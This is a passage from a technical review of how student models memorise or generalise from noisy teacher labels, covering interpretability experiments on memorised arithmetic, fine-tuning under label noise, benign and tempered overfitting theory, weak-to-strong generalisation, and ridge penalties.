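Du and colleagues first looked for the correct answer in the addition model's intermediate layers by decoding each layer as if it were the last. The model often computes the correct digit and then overwrites it with the memorised one. Decoding the second-to-last layer gave the correct digit for about 50% of the mislabelled sums and the memorised digit for about 10%, compared with about 0% and 100% in the last layer.

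The correct answer could still be a by-product that plays no part in producing the wrong one. To test this, Du and colleagues removed information about the bridge person, Drew, from the two-hop model's activity. They trained a linear classifier to identify Drew from the activity in a layer, deleted the directions it used, and repeated this until a new classifier was right less than 10% of the time. When the model continued from the altered activity, the probability of the memorised wrong answer dropped substantially, with the largest drop at layer 2. So the model partly relies on identifying the correct mentor to produce the memorised wrong name.

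The drop was smaller than for correct answers to new questions, so the bridge person cannot be the only route. The controls could also be stronger. Each deleted only one direction, whereas a classifier for 20 people can use up to 20 directions, so part of the damage may come from the amount of activity removed.

Other interventions suggest that the model draws on many parts of the input to produce a memorised answer. Disabling the attention heads that read the names and relations badly damaged answers to new questions but damaged memorised answers less. In the addition model, disabling the heads that read the thousands digits hurt correct addition most. Disabling those that read the hundreds digits hurt memorised answers about as much, but had little effect on correct addition.

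The adjustments are small. In one example, the training data gave 3536 + 4028 as 6108 instead of 7564. Du and colleagues found a neuron whose activity for this sum fell from 2.07 before memorisation to 0.18 after it. Its response to other sums kept the same overall shape but became noisier. When they replaced the activity of the neurons in the higher layers with their activity at step 1,000, most of the memorised answers disappeared, while new sums were hardly affected.

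These models were small, and at most 10% of their labels were wrong. Du and colleagues also trained a model with 0.5 billion parameters from scratch on the addition task and again found the correct digit in earlier layers and the memorised one in later layers. They do not claim that the general rule always comes before memorisation.

### A task where the wrong labels come first

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the opposite order on a different arithmetic task. They trained a two-layer network, not a language model, to take two numbers from 0 to 112 and output the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. They put half of the 12,769 possible pairs in the training set and gave some of these a random wrong remainder. Training ran for 200,000 steps, each using the whole training set (full-batch training).

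Near the start of training, accuracy on the wrong labels rose before accuracy on the correct ones, and this lead was larger when there were fewer wrong labels. Large networks soon fitted both completely, but accuracy on unseen pairs improved only much later, a delay known as grokking.

Liu and Lu attribute this to the gradients. At the start of training, the correct and wrong labels pull the weights in partly opposite directions. A single step still lowers the loss on both groups, but there are fewer wrong labels, so each one can get a larger share of the improvement.

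The task itself may also contribute. For a given first number, each remainder is the correct answer for exactly one second number. At 30% noise, a correctly labelled example therefore shares its first number and labelled remainder with about 0.15 other training examples on average, all of them mislabelled, while a wrongly labelled example shares them with about 0.5. A network that has learned only which remainders are common for each number will fit the wrong labels better. This advantage shrinks as the noise rate rises, which matches what Liu and Lu observed.

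They report the same order for handwritten digits, but those numbers do not show memorisation. With 5% of labels wrong, the network matched 10.9% of the wrong labels and 2.9% of the correct ones after one epoch, then 6.5% and 46.3% after two. A network that had learned nothing from the wrong labels, and spread its mistakes evenly over the nine other digits, would match 10.8% of the wrong labels by chance after one epoch and 6.0% after two.

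The result on remainders still limits the "clean first" rule, because networks learn correct labels first only when those labels follow an easy pattern. Ordinary addition has one, since the leading digits of the two numbers are a good guide to the leading digit of the sum. Remainders have no such pattern, so the network has to fit correct labels one by one, just like wrong ones. In such cases, stopping early leaves a student that has learned nothing useful, and the small-loss rule may throw out correct labels.

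Batch size matters too. Liu and Lu expect the wrong labels to lose most or all of their lead when each step uses only a small batch of examples, because a step that helps to fit the wrong labels in one batch does little to fit those in the next. Du and colleagues used batches of 2,048 from their 40,000 sums. Since the two experiments differ in task, architecture and batch size, we cannot tell from them which difference reversed the order.

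Both experiments suggest that a network can learn the rule and the exceptions together. On clean data, networks solve the remainder task with periodic weights, so Liu and Lu kept only the strongest frequency in each neuron. Even with 80% of the training labels wrong, the filtered network was almost perfect on unseen pairs. In a transformer, a similar filter raised test accuracy from 76.8% to 87.8% and cut accuracy on the wrong labels from 100% to 36.8%. But this filtering requires knowing the form of the solution in advance. When Liu and Lu selected whole neurons without that knowledge, the gain was much smaller.

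### Wrong labels in fine-tuning

A student language model has usually been pretrained on a large body of text before it sees any teacher labels. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) covers this case with three pretrained models: GPT-2 (124 million parameters), Qwen2 (0.5 billion) and Llama-2 (7 billion). The tasks were judging whether a review is positive, answering questions about a passage, and translating from English to French, with 10,000 to 20,000 training examples each. A wrong label was a reversed judgement, an answer to some other question or an unrelated French sentence. The table gives scores on clean test data by the share of wrong labels in training.

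| Task and measure | Model | No noise | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, accuracy (%) | GPT-2 | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
| | Qwen2 | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |
| Questions, F1 (overlap with the right answer) | GPT-2 | 35.5 | 33.7 | 32.6 | 31.6 |
| | Qwen2 | 68.0 | 60.9 | 51.9 | 49.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 85.7 | 79.0 | 52.2 | 73.9 |
| Translation, BLEU (overlap with a reference) | GPT-2 | 5.1 | 3.8 | 2.5 | 1.8 |
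| | Qwen2 | 44.8 | 43.5 | 42.4 | 42.7 |
| | Llama-2 | 52.0 | 51.9 | 50.0 | 50.4 |

Spelling and grammar mistakes in the inputs did far less damage. They never lowered a score by more than about 2 points, and sometimes raised it.

The individual figures are unreliable. Llama-2 did better on reviews with 30% wrong labels than with none, and better on questions with 40% than with 30%. Repeating the 40% run on reviews with three other random seeds gave accuracies of 95.7%, 83.5% and 27.2%. The GPT-2 result of 75.5% appears to come from flips chosen for their influence on training, and accuracy was 82.3% with randomly chosen flips.

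The experiment measures final test scores, not how many wrong labels the models had memorised or when. Most runs made only two or three passes over the data, so a low score does not necessarily mean the model had memorised individual wrong labels.

### Does low-rank fine-tuning limit memorisation?

Low-rank fine-tuning (LoRA) keeps the pretrained weights fixed and adds a correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose shared narrow dimension is the rank. For a 768 × 768 matrix and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 2 × 768 × 8 = 12,288 numbers instead of 589,824. A student with so few trainable numbers might learn the general pattern but lack the capacity to memorise the exceptions.

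The evidence that low-rank fine-tuning copes better with wrong labels is mixed. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites a 2024 finding by Kim and colleagues that low-rank fine-tuning and similar methods generally coped better than full fine-tuning when 20% to 60% of labels were wrong, which they attributed to the low rank. But in the paper's own experiments, GPT-2 scored 73.9% on reviews with low-rank fine-tuning and 75.5% with full fine-tuning, both at 40% noise. Qwen2 lost 37 points on the same task with low-rank fine-tuning.

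A low rank is not necessarily a tight limit. In the example, the correction to just one matrix has more trainable parameters than the training set has reviews. Without a count of the wrong labels each method fits, we can't tell whether low rank prevents memorisation, delays it or does neither.

### What decides the order

Whether a student learns the correct labels first seems to depend most on the task. It does so when those labels follow a pattern it can learn quickly, and how quickly it learns depends on what it already knows. Pretraining should therefore favour the correct labels, since a pretrained model may already have the features it needs. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites one result that fits this. Tänzer, Ruder and Rei (2022) fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, on noisy labels for names in text, and found a fitting phase, then a settled phase, and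 only then memorisation. But Du and colleagues trained from scratch, as did Liu and Lu, so neither experiment tests the effect of pretraining.

Model size affects whether networks memorise wrong labels and how fast. In Liu and Lu's experiments, larger networks memorised faster, while networks too small to fit every label often gave the true answer for mislabelled pairs. Strong weight decay had a similar effect to using a smaller network. Shape also matters. Du and colleagues found that a model with four layers of width 256 memorised all the wrong sums, but one with eight layers of width 128 did not. Changing size alone did not reverse the order in either experiment.

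The effect of the noise rate is harder to assess. Du and colleagues found that models learned the correct answers first at noise rates from 2% to 10%, which is low for a weak teacher. At higher rates, correct labels outnumber wrong ones by less, so training pushes the model less strongly towards the shared pattern. In the toy student, this push falls from 6,000 at 20% noise to 2,000 at 40%. The fine-tuning scores are worse at 40% in most cases, but they don't show when in training the damage occurred.

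Nearly all this evidence comes from random errors, but teachers mostly make systematic ones. Zhu and colleagues (2022) found that BERT withstood artificial label noise but did much worse when the errors were realistic and depended on the input. We would expect this if a student learns its teacher's consistent mistakes early, along with everything else. Confirming that would require tracking when in training a student learns a known systematic error, which none of these experiments does.

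## Can a model fit every wrong label and still predict well?

An interpolating student can predict well if each wrong label changes the student's output on that one training example and almost nowhere else. Neither the nearest-neighbour student nor least squares near d = n meets this condition.

Benign overfitting means that a student fits every noisy label and its excess error still goes to zero as the data grow. The noise therefore does little harm when there is enough data, but stopping earlier might have given an even lower error.

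### How weak features absorb the noise

Suppose the email student has one strong feature s, which is +1 when the correct answer is yes and −1 when it is no. It also has a million weak features unrelated to the answer, each an independent normal random number with variance 0.0001. The clerk again flips 20% of 10,000 labels, now written as +1 and −1, and the student uses the minimum-norm fit.

The squares of one email's weak features sum to about 100. If we multiply each weak feature of one email by the same feature of another email and add up the products, the total is typically within about 0.1 of zero. The student can therefore use an email's pattern of weak features to shift its output on that email by any amount while hardly changing its outputs on other emails.

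Write w for the weight on the strong feature. Whatever w·s leaves unexplained on a training email, the weak features have to supply, and supplying an amount r adds about r²/100 to the squared weights. The minimum-norm fit therefore minimises approximately

w² + (1/100) Σᵢ (yᵢ − w sᵢ)².

This is ridge regression on the strong feature alone. The weak features act as a ridge penalty, although the student has no explicit penalty and fits every label. The solution is w = 0.6 × 10,000 / (10,000 + 100) ≈ 0.594, where 0.6 is the average of yᵢsᵢ.

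For a training email whose correct answer is yes but whose label the clerk flipped, the strong feature contributes +0.594 and the weak features −1.594, so the output is −1, matching the wrong label. On a new email, the strong feature again contributes ±0.594. The weak features, having fitted the leftovers from all n = 10,000 training emails, add random noise with variance 0.64 × n/(N − n), where N is the number of weak features and 0.64 is the average squared leftover. The standard deviation is about 0.08, so the noise would have to exceed seven standard deviations to change the answer, and the student is right on practically every new email.

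The student's accuracy depends heavily on the number of weak features. With 20,000 of them and the same total variance, the standard deviation is about 0.8, and the student gets about 23% of new emails wrong, more than the clerk does.

### The condition on the spectrum

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2020), in *Benign overfitting in linear regression*, characterised the linear problems in which the minimum-norm fit is nearly optimal. Their condition concerns the spectrum of the inputs, meaning the variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … along the independent directions in the data, from strongest to weakest. After setting aside the k strongest directions, they measure the rest with two "effective ranks":

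- r_k = (Σᵢ₍ᵢ>k₎ λᵢ) / λ_{k+1}
- R_k = (Σᵢ₍ᵢ>k₎ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ₍ᵢ>k₎ λᵢ²

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both numbers simply count them. If a few dominate, both numbers are smaller than the count. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least b·n, where b is a fixed constant. Overfitting is benign if three ratios go to zero as n grows:

- r₀/n, so that the total variance is small enough, relative to the strongest direction, for the student to learn the signal;
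- k*/n, so that there are few strong directions per label;
- n/R_{k*}, so that the weak directions far outnumber the labels.

In the email example with b = 1, all three ratios are small. The first, r₀/n, is 101/10,000 ≈ 0.01. Only one direction is strong, so k*/n is 0.0001, and R₁ is a million, so n/R₁ is 0.01.

In the isotropic case with 1,000 dimensions and 100 labels, the noise term in the least-squares formulas was only 0.11σ², but the student missed 90% of the signal. n/R₀ is fairly small there, at 0.1, but r₀/n is 10. Because no direction is stronger than the rest, the fit spreads the signal as thinly as the noise. A benign fit needs a few strong directions to carry the signal and a great many weak ones to absorb the noise.

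Bartlett and colleagues also found that a much narrower range of spectra satisfies the condition when inputs are infinite-dimensional than when their dimension is finite but grows faster than n. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) recovers the same criterion when the size of the weights is measured by the usual sum of squares. For other measures, such as the sum of absolute values, it finds that the answer can differ sharply between Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs.

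### Benign, tempered and catastrophic

Fitting every wrong label can harm a model's predictions without making them useless, and there is a wide range between those extremes. *Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (Mallinar, Simon and colleagues, 2022) sorts training methods by what happens to their excess error as the number of training examples grows. It goes to zero for a benign method and to a positive constant for a tempered one. For a catastrophic method, it goes to infinity in regression, or to the error of random guessing in classification. A student that gives each input the label of the nearest training example is tempered.

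They worked out which spectra lead to each class in kernel regression (linear regression on a fixed, usually infinite list of features). In the table, σ² is the variance of the label noise, the exponent a is greater than 1, and there is no ridge penalty.

| Variance along direction i | Limit of the excess error | Class | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / (i (ln i)^a) | 0 | Benign | No well-known kernel in fixed dimension |
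| 1 / i^a | (a − 1)σ² | Tempered | Laplace kernel; very wide ReLU networks |
| i^(−ln i), or faster decay | Infinite | Catastrophic | Gaussian kernel |

The effective ranks show why a power law is not benign. If the variances fall as 1/i^a, then r_k is about k/(a − 1), so k* grows in proportion to n. As labels are added, more directions become strong enough to carry noise into predictions, and k*/n does not shrink to zero. In the benign row, k*/n does shrink to zero, but only as fast as 1/ln n, so going from a thousand labels to a million only halves it.

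For the Laplace kernel on d-dimensional data, the exponent is (d + 1)/d, so the excess error tends to about σ²/d. However many labels the student gets, the remaining excess error is about a tenth of the noise variance in ten dimensions and about a hundredth in a hundred dimensions. The derivation uses approximations from statistical physics that are not fully rigorous, though simulations agreed with it closely. Kernel regression with a positive ridge penalty λ is benign for all these spectra, provided that λ shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

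### Where trained networks fell

Mallinar and colleagues trained image networks on growing amounts of data with randomly flipped labels. One task was to tell animals from vehicles in the CIFAR-10 photographs. When the networks fitted every label, their error on correctly labelled test images levelled off above zero, and at a higher level when more labels were flipped. Across their classification tasks, error eventually rose by about one percentage point for each extra percentage point of label noise, as it does for the nearest-neighbour rule.

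Even when the correct label was the same for every input, a three-layer network that interpolated slightly noisy labels did not learn to predict that label everywhere. When networks were trained to distinguish the digits 0 and 1 in photographs, those stopped at the best point in training approached zero error as the data grew. Those trained to interpolation still showed tempered overfitting, meaning that their error levelled off between zero and chance.

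In a regression experiment, the team tracked test error during training. The correct output was always 1, and the labels were 1 plus normal noise. The network soon came close to the best possible test error. Once its training loss fell below the variance of the noise, it had to be fitting noise, and from then on test error rose until it levelled off.

The datasets were of moderate size, and Mallinar and colleagues leave open whether networks overfit benignly on some other tasks. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) gives a theoretical result that also points towards tempered behaviour. The result concerns a network drawn at random from all those that fit the labels, when a much smaller network could represent the truth. If a share ε of the labels is wrong, the random network errs on a share of new inputs that is at most of order W·ε, where W is its width. The bound holds even if an adversary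 chooses the wrong labels. However, it is loose. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is informative for a network of width 1,000 only if fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong. It also applies to random draws, which no one can carry out in practice, and not to networks trained by gradient descent.

### Stored noise and expressed noise

Every interpolating student has memorised all its wrong labels, so the amount of memorisation cannot explain why some predict much better than others. In the single-author preprint *What Interpolators Store and What They Express*, Nikolaou (2026) uses the entropy H(Y | X) to quantify this memorisation. H(Y | X) measures how uncertain a label remains once the input is known, and is 0.72 bits for a label that flips with probability 0.2. Nikolaou proves that every interpolating student stores exactly n·H(Y | X) bits of label noise, whatever its architecture.

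Models that fit every wrong label can differ in how much the noise affects their predictions on new inputs. This can be measured by retraining the student many times on fresh samples and recording its answer to the same new input each time. The expressed information V is the entropy of those answers. If the answer never changes, the particular labels flipped in any one sample made no difference to it, and V is zero. If 10% of retrainings give the other answer, V is 0.47 bits.

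Nikolaou compares five learners on an artificial task. Each input is a number from 0 to 7 together with 16 random bits, and the correct label depends only on whether the number is at least 4. Labels are flipped with probability 0.2 for even numbers and 0.1 for odd ones, so on average 15% are wrong. With 4,096 training examples, each learner stores about 2,437 bits of noise and has a training error of 0.001.

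| Learner | Expressed information (bits) | Excess error |
|---|---|---|
| Memorise-and-smooth | 0.007 | 0.001 |
| Random forest | 0.045 | 0.005 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.406 | 0.064 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.642 | 0.125 |
| Single full-depth decision tree | 0.660 | 0.131 |

The memorise-and-smooth learner keeps a look-up table of its training labels. If an input is in the table, the learner returns the stored label. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote among training examples with the same number. New inputs almost never match a stored one, so the learner rarely returns a memorised wrong label for them. A random forest does something similar without an explicit table. Each of its trees memorises labels, but averaging over the trees removes most of the effect of any single label on new inputs.

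These excess errors count disagreements with fresh noisy labels, so they understate the errors against the truth. With unlimited data, the nearest neighbour would give the wrong answer on 20% of even numbers and 10% of odd ones, or 15% overall. Its excess error on Nikolaou's measure would be

½ × 0.6 × 0.2 + ½ × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.10,

where 0.6 and 0.8 are the differences between the probabilities of a correct and a flipped label.

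Nikolaou shows that, for two classes, excess error comes only from expressed information and from "modal bias", meaning mistakes that most retrainings repeat. A majority vote over many independently trained copies quickly removes the expressed noise but does not change the modal bias. In minimum-norm least squares, the squared-error version of expressed information is the noise term that Bartlett and colleagues analysed, so we can use their condition to identify when the fit stores noise without expressing it.

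The table shows that interpolating learners can differ by a factor of a hundred, but Nikolaou designed the task to make the quantities computable and built the best learner for it. The measure also doesn't detect when a teacher is consistently wrong. Under the refund rule the email determines the label, so there is no label noise to store. Every retrained student gives the teacher's answer, and expressed information is close to zero even though the student repeats all the teacher's mistakes. Nikolaou's excess error would also be zero, because it is measured against the most likely label for each input.

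### Fitting a teacher's mistakes without repeating them

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) gives an example in which a student fits all of its teacher's mistakes on the training examples but repeats only some of them on new inputs.

The true label y is a standard normal number. The teacher's useful feature is a noisy version of y, √0.6·y + √0.4·ζ, where ζ is a standard normal number independent of y. Training on true labels gives the teacher the best prediction that this feature allows, 0.6y + 0.49ζ. The error is therefore 0.4y − 0.49ζ, with a mean square of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.40.

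The student has one strong feature, equal to y, and a very large number of weak random ones (the proof needs many more than n²). It trains on the teacher's labels until its training loss is almost zero. The strong feature can account for the 0.6y in each label but not the 0.49ζ, so the student fits that part through the weak features, separately for each example, as the email student did with the clerk's flips. On a new input the weak features contribute almost nothing, so the student predicts about 0.6y and its mean squared error is 0.4² = 0.16.

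These figures are squared errors, not the share of inputs answered wrongly. The labels have variance 1, and a student that always answered zero would have an error of 1. If only the sign of y mattered, the teacher would be wrong on about 22% of inputs and the student on almost none.

The remaining error arises because the teacher predicts only 0.6 of the true value. The student learns to do the same because this error depends on y, which the student sees. A student will also reproduce the teacher's other errors if it can see what caused them. For example, if the student had a second strong feature equal to ζ, it would predict 0.6y + 0.49ζ on new inputs and have the teacher's error of 0.40.

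The example also shows that misfit on the training examples can be misleading. The student and teacher hardly disagree on those examples, but their mean squared disagreement on new inputs is 0.24. The student's gain over its teacher, 0.40 − 0.16, is also 0.24. This is the equality between gain and misfit that Charikar and colleagues found for linear students, with misfit measured on new inputs.

Xue and colleagues prove a general version for models that train a linear final layer on fixed features. Let y now stand for the list of true labels on the student's n training inputs. Let P_w y be the part of it that the teacher can produce through its strong features, and define P_s in the same way for the student. The mean squared difference between a student trained on teacher labels and the same student trained on true labels is then about

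(1/n) ‖P_s (I − P_w) y‖².

The teacher's error is (I − P_w) y, and P_s keeps the part of it that the student's strong features can produce. However closely the student fits the rest of the error, only that part carries over to its predictions on new inputs.

In experiments with language models, a measure based on this formula correlated with the student's error across different teachers, even when training changed all the student's weights. This supports the idea that mistakes pass from teacher to student through shared features, but it doesn't show that the students fitted the teacher's other mistakes without harming their predictions.

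### Labels barely better than guessing

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2025) proves that a student can succeed on yes-or-no questions even when its teacher does little better than guessing. The teacher trains on n correct labels, and its accuracy tends to 50% as n grows. It then labels a larger set of m examples for the student. Both models use the minimum-norm fit, so the student reproduces every label it receives.

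Both models have a few strong features, one of which determines the correct answer, and many weak ones. The strong features stand out more in the student. For example, suppose each model has n² features, of which n^0.25 are strong. The weak features have variance of about 1, while the strong ones have variance n^0.75 in the student and n^0.4 in the teacher. The theorem's threshold is then m = n^1.1. If m grows more slowly than that, the student's accuracy tends to that of random guessing; if m grows faster, it tends to 100%, at least up to n^1.25, where the theorem's conditions stop holding.

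The proof splits the student's score on a new input into a multiple of the true signal and some independent noise. If the ratio of signal to noise is ρ, the student's accuracy is ½ + arctan(ρ)/π, which is 53% at ρ = 0.1, 75% at ρ = 1 and 97% at ρ = 10. Each teacher label is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong, but this bias is always towards the same strong feature, so it accumulates across labels. The teacher's mistakes come mostly from its many weak features, which are also weak for the student.

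Accuracy jumps from chance level to perfect only in the limit. In simulations with n = 50, it rose gradually as the student received more labels.

This student has every feature that its teacher has, so it could copy the teacher exactly. It does not, because the minimum-norm fit makes little use of weak features on new inputs. Both proofs therefore assume that the student's strong features cannot reproduce the teacher's mistakes on new inputs. This assumption probably fails for the refund rule, since any capable language model will have a strong feature for the word "refund".

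Wu and Sahai expect, but don't prove, that the student will imitate the teacher's mistakes when the assumption is only partly true. If the mistakes lie along a direction of moderate strength for the student, enough labels will teach the student to make them. They also expect imitation once the labels far outnumber the student's features, because no spare directions are left to absorb the mistakes. Adding teacher labels can therefore help the student predict well at first and later lead it to copy the teacher's mistakes.

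### When more data do not help

Benign overfitting can also be impossible. In *Harmful Overfitting in Sobolev Spaces*, Karhadkar, Sietsema and colleagues (2026) study students that fit every noisy label with a function that is as smooth as possible, or nearly so. They measure smoothness by a Sobolev norm, which adds up the sizes of a function and its derivatives up to some order k. The inputs have a fixed dimension d.

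The excess error of every such student provably stays above a positive constant, with high probability, however large n becomes. The constant is smaller for students that are allowed to be less smooth. The proof covers orders k between d/p and 1.5d/p, where p is the power to which the norm raises the derivatives. For p = 2 and ten-dimensional inputs, k can be 6 or 7.

Among n points scattered in d dimensions, neighbours are typically about n^(−1/d) apart, so each point has a region of volume about 1/n to itself. To fit a wrong label, the student's output must move away from the truth at that point and then return to it. A smooth function cannot return at once, so it stays wrong over a fixed share of the point's region. The number of wrong labels grows in proportion to n, while the error each one adds shrinks as 1/n, so the total error they add does not change as n grows.

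This proof concerns labels that are random given the input, like the clerk's, and not a teacher whose labels follow a smooth rule.

In the benign results, the number of features grows faster than the number of labels, n. It grows as n² in the example for Wu and Sahai's theorem, and faster than that in Xue and colleagues' example. Karhadkar and colleagues instead keep the dimension fixed as the number of labels grows. They cite a 2023 proof by Kornowski and colleagues that the same kind of two-layer network overfits benignly when the dimension exceeds roughly n² log n, but that its overfitting is only tempered in one dimension.

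Dimension is only part of the explanation. Karhadkar and colleagues also cite a 2023 result by Haas and colleagues, in which kernel regression with a suitable kernel width interpolates noisy labels and still converges to the truth. The memorise-and-smooth learner's output also need not be smooth, since it can jump at a stored input and return to normal at the next one. In both high and low dimensions, good prediction depends on whether the student can confine its response to a wrong label to inputs that new data almost never reach. Many weak features or very narrow spikes make this possible, but a preference for smooth functions in a fixed dimension rules it out.

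## How does a ridge penalty balance fidelity to the teacher against error?

A ridge penalty reduces the student's agreement with its teacher by different amounts in different directions in the data. The student becomes more accurate if the penalty removes more of the error in the teacher's labels than of the correct signal.

### How much of each direction the student keeps

Take a linear student whose teacher is also linear, and split the inputs into independent directions. Let s be the variance of the inputs along one of them, t the teacher's weight there and b the student's. The average squared disagreement from this direction is s(t − b)², and the penalty adds λb². Setting the derivative of the sum to zero gives −2s(t − b) + 2λb = 0, so

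b = t × s / (s + λ).

The ridge filter, s/(s + λ), is the fraction of the teacher's weight that the student keeps along a direction with variance s. The student keeps almost all of the weight when s is much larger than λ, half when s equals λ, and almost none when s is much smaller. At λ = 0.05, it keeps 95% of the weight along a direction with variance 1 and 17% along a direction with variance 0.01.

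Throughout the table, the truth contributes 1 to the variance of the labels and the teacher's mistake adds a squared error of 0.25. The cases differ only in the directions of the truth and the mistake.

| Truth lies where | Mistake lies where | Teacher's squared error | Student's squared error at λ = 0.05 | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s = 1 | s = 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| s = 0.01 | s = 1 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

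The filter removes whatever depends on weak features of the student's inputs, whether it is right or wrong. It therefore works well on teachers whose mistakes depend on weak features, but does little against the refund rule, which relies on a strong one.

### An example with equal variances

When every direction has the same variance, the filter shrinks them all equally. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) shows that a penalty can still help in this case. The inputs are lists of independent standard normal numbers, so s = 1 in every direction. The teacher trains on true labels with random noise added, then labels fresh inputs. The student trains only on the teacher's labels.

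Suppose the true weights β have squared length 1, the noise has variance 1, and the teacher is fitted without a penalty on twice as many examples as features. The teacher's excess error is 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1 by the least-squares formula. Its weights are β + e, where e has squared length 1 and is nearly perpendicular to β when there are many features.

Give the student unlimited teacher labels. The filter is 1/(1 + λ) in every direction, so the student's weights are (β + e)/(1 + λ). The student misses a share λ/(1 + λ) of β and keeps a share 1/(1 + λ) of e, which gives

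excess error = (λ² + 1)/(1 + λ)², misfit = 2λ²/(1 + λ)².

| λ | Share of the teacher's weights kept | Excess error | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.83 | 1.65 |
| Very large | 0% | 1 | 2 |

The best student has half the teacher's excess error and disagrees substantially with the teacher. Misfit alone doesn't determine how good a student is, since students with misfits of 0.02 and 1.65 are equally good.

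The teacher has turned the random noise in its training labels into a fixed set of weights e. For the student, e is a systematic error that it could learn exactly. Shrinkage helps because e makes the teacher's weights too long. Their squared length is 2, while that of the true weights is 1.

Suppose the true weights are β, the teacher's weights are β + e, and the student keeps a share c of the teacher's weights. The student's error is then ‖c(β + e) − β‖². Its derivative at c = 1 is 2⟨β + e, e⟩, so a little shrinkage helps exactly when the teacher's error has a positive inner product with the teacher's weights. This is true whether or not e comes from noise. Shrinkage therefore suits a teacher that exaggerates but not one that is too cautious.

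The gain is only in squared error. Halving all the weights never changes the sign of the output, so on a yes-or-no task this student gives the same answers as its teacher, and both are wrong on 25% of inputs. With fewer labels the student would do worse, because chance variation in its inputs would turn its weights away from the teacher's without turning them towards the true ones.

### Why it is better to penalise the teacher

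The teacher could also have been fitted with a ridge penalty. Moniri and Hassani recall from earlier work that the best penalty in this setting is σ²γ, where γ is the number of features per training example (0.5 here). With σ² = 1, the excess error at the best penalty is (√(1 + 4γ²) − 1)/(2γ).

| Features per example (γ) | Excess error without a penalty | With the best penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
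| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 0.9 | 9.0 | 0.59 |
| 1 | Infinite | 0.62 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.78 |

The same figures hold for any linear student that learns from labels with random errors. The penalty removes the peak at γ = 1 and has little effect when there are many examples.

At γ = 0.5, the penalised teacher has an error of 0.41, while the best student of the unpenalised teacher has an error of 0.50. The inputs have equal variance in the population, but in the teacher's finite sample the variance ranges from about 0.09 to 2.9 depending on the direction, and least squares puts most of the noise into the low-variance directions. A penalty of 0.5 keeps 15% of the fit along the weakest direction and 85% along the strongest, so it shrinks the fit most where the noise is greatest. The student is trained on fresh inputs, which don't show which directions had low variance in the teacher's sample, so it can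 only shrink all directions equally. The penalised teacher's fit is also closer in direction to the truth, and it gets 22% of yes-or-no questions wrong instead of 25%.

### Which teachers a ridge student can beat

Moniri and Hassani work out both models' errors in the limit where the number of features and the two numbers of examples grow in proportion. Whether the student can win depends on the teacher's penalty and on how many examples the student has:

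- If the teacher's penalty is at or above its best value, no ridge student trained on its labels does better.
- If the teacher's penalty is too small and the student has more examples than features, any small enough positive penalty makes the student better than the teacher.
- If the teacher's penalty is too small and the student has fewer examples than features, the student wins only for penalties within a certain band, and only if the teacher is under-penalised by enough. Otherwise it never wins.

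The overlap condition explains the limit on well-penalised teachers. At the best penalty, the teacher's error is on average perpendicular to its weights, so rescaling them does not reduce the error. Above that penalty, the weights are too short, and shrinking them further increases the error.

A student with few examples is at a disadvantage because it misses the part of the teacher's weights that its inputs do not span. Suppose there are 400 features, the teacher trains without a penalty on 900 noisy true labels, and the student gets 200 teacher labels. The teacher's excess error is 400/500 = 0.8. According to the limiting formula, the student's excess error is 0.90 with no penalty, 0.755 at λ = 1 and 1 with a very large penalty. It is lower than the teacher's for λ between about 0.26 and 3.9. If the teacher had trained on 1,200 examples, its excess error would be 0.5, and this student could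 not match it at any λ.

The formulas closely matched simulations with 500 features. The formulas describe linear models with Gaussian inputs, so the threshold values mean little for other student models.

### A penalty that spares the right direction

To beat a teacher that already uses the best possible penalty, the student needs information that the teacher's labels lack. Moniri and Hassani supply it through a weighted penalty, λ‖Γ⁻¹b‖², where b is the student's vector of weights and the matrix Γ sets how strongly each direction is penalised. They barely penalise one direction, u, and penalise all others at the usual strength. They measure how close u is to the true weights by ζ, the cosine of the angle between them.

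With unlimited labels, the student keeps the teacher's full weight along u and shrinks the rest. For the teacher with an excess error of 0.41, when ζ = 0.9, the formula gives the student an excess error of 0.29 at the best penalty, about 1.8. The student also gets fewer yes-or-no questions wrong, 13% against the teacher's 22%. At ζ = 0.7 the excess error falls only from 0.41 to 0.38, and at ζ = 0 the student does no better than the teacher.

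The weighted penalty is equivalent to an ordinary ridge penalty on the output weights of a two-layer linear network whose first layer amplifies u. Moniri and Hassani treat this as a simple model of pretraining, in which the student has already learned from other tasks which directions tend to matter. But if pretraining had amplified a direction along which the teacher is wrong, the penalty would do less to remove the teacher's error.

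They also study a nonlinear case with no penalty. The true function is the sum of an easy part and a hard part, and the teacher learns only the easy part from a single gradient step. A student that learned the hard part in pretraining can then learn the easy part from the teacher's labels, also in one step, so it has both. They warn that long training on those labels could make the student forget the hard part.

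### Can the student's error fall at a faster rate?

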